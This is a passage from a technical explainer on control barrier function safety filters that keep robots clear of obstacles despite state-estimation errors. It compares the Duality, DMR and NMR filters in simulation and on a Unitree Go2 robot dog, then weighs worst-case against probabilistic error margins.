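Checking every state in a continuous set would take infinitely many inequalities. To avoid this, Tan and colleagues' filter, the Duality CBF, takes the pairs (a, b) for all the possible states and fills in the gaps between them to make a convex shape. This rules out no additional actions, because the condition is linear in a and b, so if it holds at two points it holds everywhere between them. The filter then encloses the shape in a polygon or an ellipse (or the equivalent in more dimensions). For such shapes, a standard result called duality replaces the infinitely many inequalities with a small optimization problem.

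In a simulated system with two state variables, the MR-CBF ran out of valid actions when the error bound exceeded 0.1, while the Duality CBF stayed safe at every error level tested. In a Segway simulation, the researchers built the ellipse from 1,000 sampled states, and the system stayed safe. However, an ellipse built this way may not contain every possible state, which weakens the proof.

A set-based filter can also steer the system into a region where no single action is safe for all the possible states. In *A Recursive CBF Framework for Safety under State Uncertainty*, Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2026) simulated a system with an error of up to 0.5 in each state variable. From several starting points, a set-based filter that satisfied its condition at every step brought the system into such a region, where the filter has no output.

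One remedy adds a second barrier that keeps b(x) above a small positive number. All the possible states then respond to the action in the same direction, so a strong enough push is safe for all of them. The second barrier needs a valid action too, which may require a third barrier, and so on until one of the barriers responds to the action in the same direction everywhere. This happens, for example, when h is a polynomial and the control enters the dynamics in the same way in every state. The added barriers shrink the safe set. The proof also assumes a single control with no size limit, so a robot with ordinary brakes may still lack a strong enough action.

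A post straight ahead creates the same difficulty as a runway when the uncertainty set includes both edges, because the robot may be slightly left or right of the post's centre. A set-based filter can't steer the robot decisively to either side, so it slows or stops the robot.

### Certifying an action after choosing it

In August 2026, Rober and colleagues proposed a compromise for obstacle avoidance, the drift-measurement-robust CBF (DMR-CBF). It takes the worst value of a over the uncertainty set, but evaluates b only at the estimate. With a_min as that worst value, the condition is

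a_min + b(x̂)u ≥ 0.

The filter can then pick a side of the post, because it considers only the steering effect at the estimated position. The true condition splits into three parts:

a(x) + b(x)u = [a_min + b(x̂)u] + [a(x) − a_min] + [b(x) − b(x̂)]u.

The filter makes the first bracket zero or positive. The second is never negative, because a_min is the lowest possible value of a. Only the last term can make the sum negative, so any violation must come from a wrong belief about what the action does.

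After choosing an action u, the filter can compute the worst case of that last term, G(u), which is b(x̂)u minus the lowest value of b(s)u over all states s in the uncertainty set. If a_min + b(x̂)u is at least G(u), the action satisfies the true condition. Rober and colleagues call this an a posteriori certificate. An action that fails the check may still be safe, but the check can't confirm it.

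For example, suppose a_min is −0.4, b(x̂) is 1, and the true b could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2. If the planner proposes no action, the filter chooses u = 0.4, the smallest action that meets its condition. The worst case is −0.4 + 0.8 × 0.4 = −0.08, which is a violation. The certificate fails because the first bracket is 0 and G is 0.08. An action of 0.5 would have passed, because the first bracket and G would both be 0.1.

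This outcome is typical. The filter changes a proposed action as little as possible, so an action it has changed meets the condition with no margin. The certificate then passes only if G is zero. G is always zero for the wall, where b is constant, but seldom zero when steering around a post. A designer who wants certified interventions has to require extra margin from the start, which makes the filter more conservative. Any certified action would also satisfy the Duality CBF's condition, so the certificate fails for any action that the DMR-CBF permits but the Duality CBF would reject. Rober and colleagues don't report how often the certificate passed in their tests.

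The DMR-CBF can also have no valid action when a set-based filter has one. In Tan and colleagues' one-dimensional example, a_min is −0.10 and b(x̂) is zero, so no action meets the DMR condition, although u = 2 is safe.

The neural measurement-robust CBF (NMR-CBF) replaces the search for a_min with a neural network that receives the estimate and the error bound and outputs a margin, the amount by which to tighten the condition. Rober and colleagues first trained the network to imitate the DMR-CBF, then fine-tuned it on simulated runs, each with a constant error drawn at random from within the bound. The training objective penalized collisions and near-collisions of the true state, changes to the planner's action, and the size of the margin. The network therefore learned to use a smaller margin where the simulated runs stayed well clear of collisions.

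This makes the filter faster and less conservative, but it loses the guarantee, because the network can set too small a margin in situations unlike its training data. Fine-tuning also optimizes the margin for a particular distribution of errors, so the margin may be too small for errors that were rare in training.

### Collision tests

Rober and colleagues compared the filters in two simulations. In the simpler one, a point robot had to reach a goal behind a round obstacle with a radius of 25 centimetres. At error level 0.3, for example, each position coordinate could be off by up to 0.3 metres and each velocity by up to half that number. They ran 1,000 trajectories for every filter and error level, each with a random starting state and a random error that stayed constant throughout.

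The DMR-CBF and NMR-CBF had no collisions at any level up to 0.5. R-CBF-QP had none up to 0.2 but failed increasingly often from 0.3 upwards. The Duality CBF was slow to get around the obstacle, and some of its runs reached the 20-second limit. GUARDIAN, the filter for attacked cameras, had collisions and many timeouts because obstacle avoidance violates its assumption of a shared safe direction.

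The other simulation used a quadrotor drone with a twelve-dimensional state, which also had to respect limits on its altitude and tilt.

| Filter | Unsafe runs, error level 0.1 | Unsafe runs, error level 0.3 | Timeouts at 0.1 and 0.3 | Computing time per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard CBF | 0.1% | 17.7% | none | 0.47 ms |
| R-CBF, γ₁ = γ₂ = 0.2 | 0% | 15.5% | none | 0.51 ms |
| R-CBF, γ₁ = γ₂ = 1.0 | 0% | 3.8% | none | 0.59 ms |
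| R-CBF-QP | 0% | 15.7% | none | 0.54 ms |
| Duality CBF | 0% | 0% | 3% and 2% | 45.28 ms |
| DMR-CBF | 0% | 0% | none | 2.27 ms |
| NMR-CBF | 0% | 0% | none | 0.57 ms |

Tripling the error raised the standard filter's failure rate from 0.1% to 17.7%. A test that stopped at error level 0.1 would have shown almost no difference in safety between the seven filters. At level 0.3, R-CBF-QP was hardly safer than the standard filter, even though it adapts to the error bound. The Duality CBF was as safe as the two new filters, but it had timeouts and needed more than twice the 20 milliseconds per step available on Daş and colleagues' tracked robot. The comparison did not include the MR-CBF.

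In the hardware trials, a Unitree Go2 robot dog had to walk past two obstacles using its own odometry, while motion-capture cameras recorded its true position. In earlier runs, the odometry had underestimated the distance travelled by up to 18%, so after walking 2 metres the robot could be 36 centimetres further along than it estimated. The researchers also added a sideways error of 15 centimetres. They ran ten trials per filter, from evenly spaced starting positions. With the standard CBF, the robot stayed safe in seven trials, hit the near obstacle in one and hit the far obstacle in two. With the NMR-CBF, it stayed safe in all ten.

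The recorded paths link the collisions to the estimation errors. In one collision, the sideways error put the estimate on the wrong side of the near obstacle. In another, the robot reached the far obstacle sooner than its odometry indicated. But there were few trials. Even if the two filters were equally safe, all three collisions would occur with the standard filter by chance about 11% of the time. Ten runs without a collision are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. The simulations had no failures in 1,000 runs, which puts the failure rate below about 0.3% by the 3/n rule.

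These figures apply to errors that nobody was trying to make harmful. The simulated errors were random, and the robot dog's came from natural drift and one fixed addition. Suppose the point robot would collide only if all four components of its error were within 10% of their limits, each in the harmful direction. In a random draw, each component has a 5% chance of this, so the chance for all four is about one in 160,000. The 1,000 runs would have only a 0.6% chance of including such a case, but a policy or an attacker searching for it could find it much sooner. The errors also stayed constant during each simulated run, so the test didn't cover a robot whose own manoeuvres make the estimate worse near an obstacle.

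The simulated test was even easier for the NMR-CBF, because the test errors were drawn at random in the same way as the training errors. On the robot dog, the researchers set the filter's error bound to cover both the added error and the growing drift. The trials therefore show that the filter works when the bound is right, but they don't show what happens when it is wrong.

Some of the other studies used deliberately misleading errors. Tan and colleagues shifted the Segway's estimated state so that it looked safer than the true state, and Nanayakkara and colleagues did something similar in their 2025 simulations. This is a harder test than random errors of the same size, but the researchers chose a fixed pattern by hand, and a search over many patterns might have found a worse one.

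### Worst-case and probabilistic margins

A worst-case margin covers every error up to a hard bound, while a probabilistic margin covers errors up to a level they have only a small probability of exceeding.

The main argument for a worst-case margin is that it doesn't depend on how often each error occurs, so selection can't weaken it. Nanayakkara and colleagues (2026) argue that probabilistic guarantees have limited use where a task demands absolute safety.

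A worst-case guarantee also holds however long the system runs. By contrast, suppose a probabilistic margin fails to cover the error in one step out of 10,000, and the robot takes 50 steps per second. In one minute it takes 3,000 steps, and if the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 26%. A team can avoid this buildup of risk by using conformal error sets calibrated on the largest error in each run, so that the failure rate applies to whole runs. Policy changes and selection can still raise that rate.

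The argument for probabilistic margins is that many errors have no useful hard bound. Normally distributed noise is unbounded. If a sensor misses a nearby obstacle and measures the background 20 metres away instead, the error can be nearly 20 metres, and a robot with that much margin could never approach anything. A margin that covers ordinary noise lets the robot work, and the team can handle rare faults separately, such as by adding a second detector of a different kind.

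In practice, worst-case methods often use probabilistic error bounds. R-CBF-QP is a worst-case method, but on the tracked robot its error bound was a 95% confidence interval from the position estimator. Even if that interval is correctly calibrated, the true error may fall outside it one time in twenty. Dean and colleagues' learned error bound is also only probabilistic. Even a "robust" filter's guarantee can't be stronger than the error bound it uses.

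A hard bound on estimation error is worth a considerable loss of performance when a planner, a training process or an attacker can select for particular errors. If nothing can, as with sensor noise that affects all the options equally, a probabilistic margin gives nearly the same protection and lets the robot do more.

### Matching the margin to the error

The procedure below starts with errors that a team can remove and ends with errors that no margin can cover.

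1. Measure any constant bias and subtract it from the estimate. A margin for a known bias wastes space.
2. For noise that nothing selects, set a probabilistic margin with a miss rate per run. If the planner chooses among N options with separate errors, correct the estimates with Bayes' rule where the error distribution is known, or divide the allowed miss rate by N.
3. For errors that vary from place to place, use a separate bound for each region, and keep the robot out of regions with no calibration data.
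4. For errors that the robot's own actions cause, let the bound depend on the action. If the wall robot's error is at most 0.3 metres plus 0.1 metres for every metre per second of speed, its limit at an estimated distance of 2 metres solves v = 2 − 0.3 − 0.1v, which gives 1.55 metres per second instead of 1.7. If an action cuts the sensor off from what it should measure, as when the robot's nose tips up, forbid the action near obstacles.
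5. For attacks, derive the bound from what the attacker is able to change. If there is no such limit, as with a mirror that can add any distance, use a sensor that the attacker can't reach or fool.

The form of the filter then depends mostly on how the action affects the margin across the uncertainty set.

| Situation | Suitable filter |
| --- | --- |
| The action has the same effect in every possible state | MR-CBF, which here only subtracts the bound |
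| The effect varies in strength but keeps its direction | Duality CBF if the computer is fast enough, otherwise MR-CBF |
| The effect changes direction, as with a post straight ahead | DMR-CBF or NMR-CBF if test evidence is enough, otherwise slow down and measure again |
| Nobody has a reliable error bound | R-CBF, with the possible overrun worked out for several error sizes |

In the post example, the DMR-CBF's certificate can pass only if the robot is safe without steering. If the robot slows down and measures again, the uncertainty set may shrink until every possible position lies on the same side of the post. A set-based filter can then steer the robot with a full safety guarantee.

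A policy trained through the new filter may encounter errors that the old policy never did, so the team has to repeat the sweep over optimization strengths with the margin in place. The team should also search for the starting state and the error, within the assumed bound, that make the true margin as small as possible. If the search finds a collision, the filter's formula, its Lipschitz constants or its learned margin is at fault, because the error was within the bound. If it finds none, the main remaining risk is that real errors exceed the bound, which the team can test only by measuring the true state.
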